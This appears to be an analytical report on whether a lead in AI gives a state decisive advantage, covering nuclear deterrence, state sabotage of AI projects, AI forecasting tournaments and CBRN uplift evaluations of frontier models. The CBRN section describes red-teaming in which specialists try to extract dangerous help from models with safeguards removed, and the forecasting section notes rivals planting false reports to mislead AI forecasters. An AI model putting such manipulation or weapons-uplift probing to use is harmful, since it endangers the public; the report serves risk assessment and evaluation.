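A weapon that cripples an enemy's networks or army is not decisive if the enemy can still destroy the attacker's cities. Nuclear-armed states try to ensure they can do this through a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a summary of an interview with two researchers who study AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes three ways AI might threaten that ability. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build a missile defence good enough to stop any weapons that survived a first strike.

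AI could help with each of these. It could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors to track submarines, or pick out missile trucks in satellite images. It might also speed up the underlying science. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Navies plan submarines for decades of service and could not replace them fast enough to keep up. Pruet and colleagues consider such a large effect of AI on science very uncertain.

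Even a great improvement may not be enough for a successful first strike. If a rival has 300 warheads and a strike destroys 95 percent of them, 15 survive, and each could destroy much of a city. Destroying all of them would take extraordinary reliability. Suppose the weapons are spread over 100 targets and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying every target is then 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per target, it is still only 37 percent. If one hidden flaw could spoil the whole attack, the outcomes would no longer be independent, and the attacker might have a better chance of total success but also a real chance of destroying almost nothing. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single target could make victory meaningless.

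Winter-Levy describes a "damage limitation" school, which has long shaped American policy and holds that even a partly successful strike has value, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, a leading state that could destroy 90 percent of its rival's arsenal would have more credible threats, even if it never carried them out. Most academic specialists reply that no realistic stake is worth losing two cities. How much damage a government would accept is a political question that better AI cannot answer. The ability to destroy 95 percent of a rival's arsenal might therefore give a state some extra leverage in a crisis, but not nearly enough to dictate terms.

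A government planning a strike would also have to trust its own AI. The attacker could not rehearse a strike on another country's entire arsenal, and testing malware on that country's launch network would risk war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI output that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as certain. Fearon doubts that AGI could produce a reliable estimate of the odds of success, because thousands of untested steps would have to go right. The attacker would therefore still need governance, one of whose jobs is to make AI outputs trustworthy enough to act on. A government that had not tested its model thoroughly would have little reason to risk its cities on the model's output, and even thorough testing would leave much uncertainty about whether a first strike would work.

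Defenders also have many cheap options. They can build decoys, cover roads with netting, move launchers at night and play recordings of submarine noise underwater. Britain's submarines carry letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. None of this requires frontier AI. According to Fearon, states worried about missile defence could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country or hide them on the seabed. He thinks only something like mass mind control would let an attacker rule out all of these options.

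Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to take such precautions as letting more people order a launch or automating retaliation, both of which would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war. A lead in AI could thus leave everyone less safe, including the leader, without giving it control over anyone.

### War and obedience

American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib infer that a country with a monopoly on AGI could win wars in third countries even if its nuclear rivals kept their arsenals. They think that if China won the race, the United States could still defend its own territory but might be unable to prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A rival's lead in AI is therefore much more dangerous for a state with neither nuclear weapons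 nor a nuclear-armed ally than for the United States or China.

The way armies fight would still give such a state some protection. Weisiger argues that superior intelligence helps less in war than in most problem-solving, because enemies learn to be unpredictable. Germany's victory over France in 1940 was a gamble, even if it looks like a triumph of planning. If French and British generals had understood sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes, they could have surrounded the German army. An AGI might have identified Germany's best gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. Modern defenders also spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, and even the best way through a well-prepared defence involves heavy losses.

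Speed has limits too. A machine that commands swarms of drones faster than any human might overwhelm a local defence, but the other side would then make those drones its main target. In Ukraine, both armies have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger concludes that an army using AGI would need constant replacements, so the speed of its factories would limit it as much as the speed of its decisions. Fearon suspects that better surveillance and targeting would on balance favour defenders, since attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. He allows one exception, that a state might gain a great deal in the short run if it could clear every intruder out of its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications.

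Winning battles does not guarantee obedience. The United States had an overwhelming technological advantage over its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but did not get the governments it wanted. North Korea resists pressure from the United States and South Korea, whose combined economies, by Winter-Levy's figure, are a thousand times as large as its own. Fearon explains this by comparing a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A regime fighting for its survival will often bid higher than a superpower with less at stake. AI-written propaganda may not help the stronger side either. Weisiger expects people under occupation to assume that any message that suits the occupier is machine-made and dismiss it, which would harden their resistance.

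The closest historical precedent for a decisive lead is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which Drexel uses. The United States did not use it to conquer the Soviet Union or to stop the Soviet bomb. 80,000 Hours attributes this to ethical, political and international constraints. American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want another war. The precedent is imperfect, because the early arsenal was small and a future government might have fewer scruples. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute points out that the Second World War, which was already under way when the bomb appeared, would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first, whereas coming second, third or fourth made less difference in the Cold War. On his account, a lead in AI is most likely to be decisive if rivals are already fighting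 for survival.

### If progress outruns adaptation

Most of these objections assume that the rival has time to respond. Decoys, jammers and new submarines take months or years. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, the leader might have a weapon before anyone else had started on a defence. Winter-Levy accepts this. He says the key issue is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt, and that "windows of vulnerability" will open if it does. A milder version of this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was for a time better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, though it never came close to being able to destroy them all.

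Some advances would also be hard to see coming. Rivals get years of warning when a state fills the ocean with sensors or builds a national missile shield, but almost none when it merely gets much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. In the latter case, b in the window formula is short, and the rival does not know that it should be working on c.

The steps of the argument are also linked, because fast progress would make each of them more likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of very fast progress, in which case each of the three steps after the initial lead has a 90 percent chance of happening. Otherwise, each step has only a 20 percent chance. The whole chain then has about an 8 percent chance, and nine-tenths of that comes from the fast case. Someone who averaged the odds for each step separately would get 27 percent per step and just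 2 percent for the chain. These numbers are invented, but they show that the chain can be a serious risk even if each step is unlikely in normal conditions.

A country that pulled ahead quickly would still face obstacles. Its generals would have to rewrite plans, test equipment and train people, all of which militaries do slowly, and its president would have less time than usual to decide whether to trust the system. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, and that thousands of people with conflicting interests have to agree on how to make and use the weapon. A 90 percent chance of compliance is therefore generous even in the fast case. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that some of the problems in a first strike may be beyond any computer, however intelligent, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Very fast progress is the best reason to take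 a decisive advantage seriously, but while it makes a first strike conceivable, it does not make one a good bet.

### Sabotage or resilience

A state that fears a rival's lead will become decisive may attack before finding out whether it does. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would do this. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, they argue, its rivals will sabotage the project, with cyberattacks if possible and strikes on data centres if necessary. Because every state knows this, none should try. They think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and they pair it with measures to keep dangerous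 AI from terrorists and to strengthen each state's economy and armed forces.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a simple model of the race between the United States and China. The two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both sabotage. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The paper also considers repeated play, in which a country can reward or punish its rival's earlier moves. Asia Society thinks repeated play is much closer to the truth, since Washington and Beijing watch each other, communicate and remember. The result of either game depends on how large the real payoffs are, which neither model establishes.

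MAIM works only if a rival can detect a bid for dominance early enough, its sabotage does enough damage, and the victim does not respond with a wider war. Each condition is doubtful. Pruet and colleagues suggest that important discoveries might happen inside a small data centre and be almost impossible to detect from outside. Even if sabotage destroys the building, a copy of the model's weights may survive. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects above all to the constant danger of a pre-emptive strike, and calls MAIM a "hyperactive" version of mutual assured destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back its weapons unless someone attacks it, whereas under MAIM it must attack because of what a rival's research might lead to, and judge correctly when ordinary progress has become a bid for dominance.

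China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could be content to be a fast follower, letting American companies take the risks and then copying their results. The measured gap of a few months makes this a reasonable plan, and an attack would destroy the research that China hoped to copy.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. If every state could survive a rival's breakthrough, each would have less to gain from rushing towards AGI and less to fear from coming second. The strategy does not aim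 to win the race or slow it down. RAND has also argued that a country that copes well with AI accidents and disruption could end up ahead of one that reached advanced AI earlier but suffered badly from its mistakes.

The main objection to this strategy is again speed. Resilience takes time and money to build, and a state that expects to ride out a breakthrough may face one it did not prepare for. Frelinger and Mueller are betting that the first state to reach AGI will not be able to win immediately. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are betting that rivals will notice a decisive project in time and stop it without starting a major war. If AI improves gradually, resilience is safer, because sabotage would risk a war to prevent a loss that the weaker side could tolerate. If it improves abruptly and in secret, both strategies could fail.

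Mueller sorts a leader's options for discouraging a preventive attack into three groups, each of which changes a different term in the condition for attacking. Protecting and dispersing data centres lowers s, the chance that an attack works. Threatening retaliation raises C, the cost of an attack, although the threat is weak against untraceable sabotage. Reassurance, such as through transparency or an agreement to share technology, lowers p, the rival's estimate of the danger. The first option is hard to reconcile with MAIM, because nobody can stop a leader whose data centres are safe from sabotage. A rival that sees the data centres being moved underground may decide to attack while it still can, unless the leader also offers reassurance.

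## What a better model adds in forecasting

A country that fears a rival's AI has to estimate how dangerous it is, and may start a war if it gets the estimate wrong. Governments regularly need other forecasts too. They want warning of a coup or an epidemic early enough to evacuate an embassy or stockpile a vaccine. In a crisis, they want to know within hours how a rival will respond to each of their options. Planners who order ships and power stations need some idea of the next twenty years. If the best AI models made much better forecasts than other models, a lead would be worth having for that reason alone.

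Forecasting is a good place to test this because AI systems and people regularly compete to predict future events, so nobody can have seen the answers. The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts.

### How an AI system makes a forecast

An AI forecaster is usually one or more frontier models inside scaffolding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system built by the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, collects recent documents and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to set a final probability.

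Each forecast naturally starts from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. If governments fell in 6 of 50 comparable crises, the base rate is 12 percent, and the model adjusts up or down for what is different this time. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for bots, prompts its own bots along these lines. It tells them to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes and how each answer might come about, and to put extra weight on the status quo. Each bot forecasts five times and submits a combination of the results. This reduces the effect of one bad run, but it doesn't help if every run relies on the same wrong article.

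Some developers add recalibration, which corrects a habit of being too cautious or too confident. A standard method adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

ln(new odds) = a × ln(old odds) + b

The developer chooses a and b to fit the bot's past forecasts. Suppose the bot has been too cautious and the best fit is a = 1.5 and b = 0. A forecast of 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes odds of 4^1.5 = 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

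AI systems can make forecasts quickly and cheaply. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it gave a probability of 7 percent and cited 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The three forecasts agree, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they are right.

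Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic to answer one tournament question. A government could therefore get an AI forecast during a crisis, and it would not need the world's best model to do so.

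### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. Before Iowa's US Senate election in November 2026, superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52 percent chance, and the betting site Polymarket gave him 43 percent. He won, so the outcome counts as 1. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23, and Polymarket scored (1 − 0.43)² = 0.32. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

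Across 16 Senate races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work. Sixteen races are also too few to rank anyone. Alaska was still counting votes when the company published, and the company assumed the challenger would win. A win for the incumbent would have raised the superforecasters' average to 0.108. One race could therefore change the score by 0.022, slightly more than the gap between superforecasters and the best AI model a year earlier.

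That gap comes from ForecastBench, a test in which the Forecasting Research Institute puts 500 yes-or-no questions to AI systems every two weeks. Half come from databases, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101. It projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

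### Bots against the best humans

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest, and on the market questions it scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it, because a small real difference could easily produce them too.

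Metaculus holds a more direct contest. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots had qualified by doing best on a separate set of questions, and they could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each team's answers and compared the two. For a question where the answer turned out to be yes, the bots' score was

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

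If the bots had forecast 60 percent and the professionals 66 percent, the bots would have scored −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
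| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the shortfall was about 0.25 percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for that gap, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 percent of the time. The interval in the last row follows from this p-value.

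Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The spring average also leaves out variation between questions. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small.

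### Old baselines and borrowed prices

ForecastBench compares today's AI with forecasts that people made in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate from older models to newer ones, which it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a product to defend, but it is right about how superforecasters normally work. A reader of the institute's earlier results complained that they were biased against AI, because they compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members. That objection does not apply to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

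Metaculus avoids both problems. It recruits people for each tournament, lets them see and discuss each other's forecasts, and compares one team with another. It also found near-parity, which makes the ForecastBench result more credible. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had not published results by early December.

The market questions have a more serious flaw. ForecastBench shows competitors the market price from ten days before the deadline, and a model can copy it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters,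 who had also seen the prices, came closest.

Dominus also compared the institute's own test models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models used simple prompts and no search, so these scores are not the best that AI can do unaided. Still, much of the measured skill on these questions comes from the market price, which any government can look up for free. There may be no market, though, for the questions a defence ministry most wants answered.

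Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied on market prices. Superforecasters did better than both in September 2025, when they kept the probability of a cut at 100 percent while the market put it in the low 90s.

Even without these problems, the tournaments would be too small to show who is ahead. The margin of error in the summer contest was about six points either way. Simple bots improve by about 0.9 points a month as new models come out, so six points is roughly seven months of progress. A tournament of this size could not reliably distinguish two models as far apart as those of the United States and China are typically estimated to be.

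### The model and the software around it

For the first year of the Metaculus tournaments, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus's own simple bots, which gave a frontier model a single prompt, regularly finished in the top ten, and one came second out of 96 in spring 2025. By that autumn, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using a frontier model, so having one no longer distinguished a bot from most others. The best simple bot fell to 14th out of 134, and then to 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

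Scaffolding took over as the main difference. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. At 0.9 points a month, this is

5 / 0.9 ≈ 6 months to 11 / 0.9 ≈ 12 months

of model progress. The middle of the range is about nine months, the figure that Astral Codex Ten cites from Metaculus. It is probably too high for ordinary good scaffolding, since the five best of 134 bots were bound to include some lucky ones. On the other hand, people in the field told Alexander that scaffolding had become more valuable since then. In November 2026, Alexander put general models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

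Both figures are comparable to the three-to-eight-month gap between the best American and Chinese models. A country eight months behind could therefore use scaffolding to forecast about as well as a leader that used none. It would fall behind again if the leader added equally good scaffolding, which the leader could easily do. Students and hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026, and the winner used commercial models such as GPT-5. A country with no frontier developer could also build a bot on commercial models, provided it was willing to send its questions to a foreign company and nobody cut off its access.

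Metaculus also provides a rough measure of the gap between American and Chinese models in forecasting. In spring 2026, it gave 65 bots the same prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, scored 11.3, and the best Chinese model, DeepSeek 3.2, scored 7.2. The difference equals four to five months of progress, but the margins of error overlap, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 scored only 8.6. At its standard setting, GPT-5.1 scored 4.6, well below DeepSeek. An American agency that limited computing time could therefore lose more accuracy than it gained from having the better model.

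Choosing among forecasts matters too. In summer 2026, the team of ten leading bots came within 0.26 points of the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, about as poor as the bot team's result two years earlier. Selecting the best bots therefore improved the score about as much as two years of better models and software. To know which ten to use, someone has to record forecasts and check them against what happened, which is a form of oversight.

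### What eight months are worth

Analysts can use the Brier score to estimate roughly what a lead is worth. Suppose a government must decide whether to evacuate an embassy. On a scale from 0 to 1, a needless evacuation is a loss of t, and staying through an attack is a loss of 1 − t. If the chance of an attack is p, evacuating has an expected loss of (1 − p) × t and staying has an expected loss of p × (1 − t). Evacuating is the better choice whenever p is greater than t, so t is the decision threshold. If t is 0.2, the government should evacuate when the chance of an attack is above 20 percent.

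Other decisions have other thresholds. Suppose that they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the government always follows the forecast. If the event happens, the government has made a mistake in every case where t was above p. Its average loss is

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)² / 2

If the event does not happen, the mistakes are the cases where t was below p, and the average loss is

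∫ from 0 to p of t dt = p² / 2

The loss is half the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The average loss over many forecasts is therefore half the Brier score. A forecast of 70 percent for an event that happens has a loss of 0.3² / 2 = 0.045.

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year. The models probably reached parity four months before the date they projected, so progress may have been somewhat faster since then. At the 2025 rate, a one-year lead is worth about 0.016 Brier points.

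| Lead | Improvement in Brier score | Saving per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 8 months | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 24 months | 0.032 | 0.016 |

An eight-month lead reduces the average loss by about half of one percent of the loss from the worst mistake. A government that went from always assuming 50 percent to using GPT-4.5 would reduce it by (0.25 − 0.101) / 2, or about 7.5 percent, which is 14 times as much. Most of the benefit comes from having a good forecaster at all. When Metaculus recalibrated the forecasts of bots from two of its tournaments, their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. This simple correction improved scores about as much as a year of model progress did on ForecastBench, though the questions were different.

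The 2025 rate may be too low for a ministry whose questions have no market price. Models improved by 0.036 a year on market questions when they did not see the price. At that rate, eight months of progress would be worth 0.012 per decision, which is more than twice the figure at the 2025 rate but still small.

### When the estimate is too low

A small improvement in Brier score can be very valuable when the forecast is of a rare disaster. Suppose that precautions against a surprise attack cost $2 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if one occurred. They are worth taking if the chance of an attack is above 2 percent. If the true chance is 5 percent, a government with an accurate forecast spends the $2 billion. A government with a forecast of 1 percent does nothing, at an expected cost of $5 billion. The accurate forecast saves $3 billion on average but improves the expected Brier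 score by only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016, which is about how much models improve in five weeks. A benchmark based on the Brier score would therefore hardly show which of two models was better at warning of disasters.

Small savings also add up. If a government makes 10,000 decisions with similar stakes, saving 0.005 of the loss from the worst possible mistake on each is equivalent to avoiding about 50 such mistakes. These savings might come from customs inspections or orders of spare parts, where cheap AI forecasts would be practical even though using human experts would not be.

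A slight edge in forecasting can be worth even more in a contest, where one side profits from the other's errors. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange. He did not expect to repeat it, because the system had already made the easiest profits and other people had started using similar AI. A state with a temporary lead in forecasting might also make most of its gains early.

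### When the estimate is too high

The tournaments use clear questions, most of which are resolved within months. Governments more often ask what will happen if they do something, such as impose sanctions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that AI had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed, which is impossible with a real election or war. De Neufville adds that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, which they cannot learn from a single probability.

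Some facts that decide events are secret. If a ruler has told only two generals about a planned invasion, a newer model cannot find the plan on the web, and a government with an older model and a good spy will forecast better. Rivals also lie, and they could plant false reports where an AI system is likely to search, whereas nobody writes Metaculus questions to fool the bots. A rival that can buy the same model can test which deceptions change its forecast.

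Chance also limits how accurate forecasts can be. If an event really has a 30 percent probability, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, think trained people are already close to this limit in geopolitics and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better. If they are right, followers will reach the same limit a few months after the leader, and a forecasting lead will then give almost no advantage. Tournament results cannot yet settle this, because the bots have caught up with the best people but have not clearly passed them.

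Bots that rely on crowd forecasts also repeat those forecasts' errors. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

AI itself may be one of the hardest subjects to forecast. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, although some experts do not think their methods are flawed. In summer 2026, these forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A government trying to judge whether a rival's AI is about to become decisive would be relying on forecasters who have repeatedly expected AI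 to progress more slowly than it did.

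## What a better model adds in assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

Estimates of how much AI could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack are much harder to check than ordinary forecasts, because such attacks are rare and nobody can stage one as an experiment. Governments have to judge how much a particular model would help someone cause harm. They also have to use AI to judge threats such as a chatbot user who may want a weapon or a state that may be hiding a weapons programme.

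### How evaluators judge a model

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want to achieve and what they already have. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno pictures an attacker climbing a ladder to a gate. A state already has many of the rungs, such as scientists, money and laboratories, while a novice has almost none. AI adds some rungs, and evaluators want to know how much closer they bring the attacker to the gate. This is the model's uplift, or how much it raises a given person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools.

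Knowledge tests usually come next because they are quick and cheap. Models now do very well on them. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, AI agents matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that required creativity. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though the study was small and involved no laboratory work. Developers keep having to write harder tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and another in which it carried out simulated laboratory work.

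Specialists then try to get dangerous help from the model, often with its safeguards off. They may find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss. But a specialist who gets a dangerous answer has shown only that the model can give one, and a beginner might not know what to ask or notice when the model is wrong. Evaluators need a controlled trial to find out what difference a model makes to ordinary users.

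### Two uplift trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest trials, which Amazon ran on a model it had not yet released. The 527 participants had little or no relevant training and were asked to plan a fictional attack in one of the four CBRN fields. Some used only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10 percent of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

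Only the plans for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, crossed the threshold in this test. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model stayed below the threshold in a second test. Even expert-level instruction gives little uplift if the user could have found the same information anyway. In the chemical field, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69 percent of cases, but the plans were technically no better than those of people with a search engine.

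The 10 percent rule can miss large relative increases in risk. If a model raised the experts' estimate of an attack's chance of success from 1 to 9 percent, the gain of 8 points would not count, even though the estimated chance would be nine times as high. The estimates are also guesses, because nobody carried out the plans.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, held in a real laboratory in Massachusetts in summer 2025. In it, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in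 the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, so there was no sign that AI helped people finish.

People with AI did tend to get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence that AI did not have a huge effect in 2025, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

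The models often gave wrong advice, which explains some of the missing uplift. For one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished, which suggested that poor hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29, or 41 percent. Those 29 may have been unusually careful, so 41 percent is probably too high for novices in general. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that the tested models made, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what today's models would do for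 a novice.

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, both of which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also never had to combine the separate steps into one project. Neither trial tested experts, who could ask better questions and catch a model's errors. But Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against treating lack of laboratory experience as a security measure, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

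### From evidence to a decision

Developers compare the evidence with thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the company's model has reached CB-1, the first of its two thresholds, which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, the second threshold, at which it would replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

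Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A developer that relied only on the 2025 laboratory trial might have released one version to everyone. Anthropic had a newer model and took the more cautious view. That seems right, because much of the trial's result came from errors that models no longer make.

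### What a lead adds to testing

The developer with the strongest model encounters new dangerous capabilities first and can study them before anyone else has them. Its government can do the same if the developer cooperates. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part. A follower lacks this access to the leader's unreleased models.

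A lead in frontier AI provides only one part of a risk assessment, the model. Companies lack the classified information they need to judge which answers are truly dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, explains in its *Research Update* (2026) that without realistic details of threats and weak points, developers struggle to design tests for nuclear risk or decide what counts as a risk.

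Laboratory trials need suitable buildings, months of work and willing participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot whose participants were on the staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, and had never done this kind of laboratory work. A state with good public laboratories could run a similar trial on any model it can buy or download.

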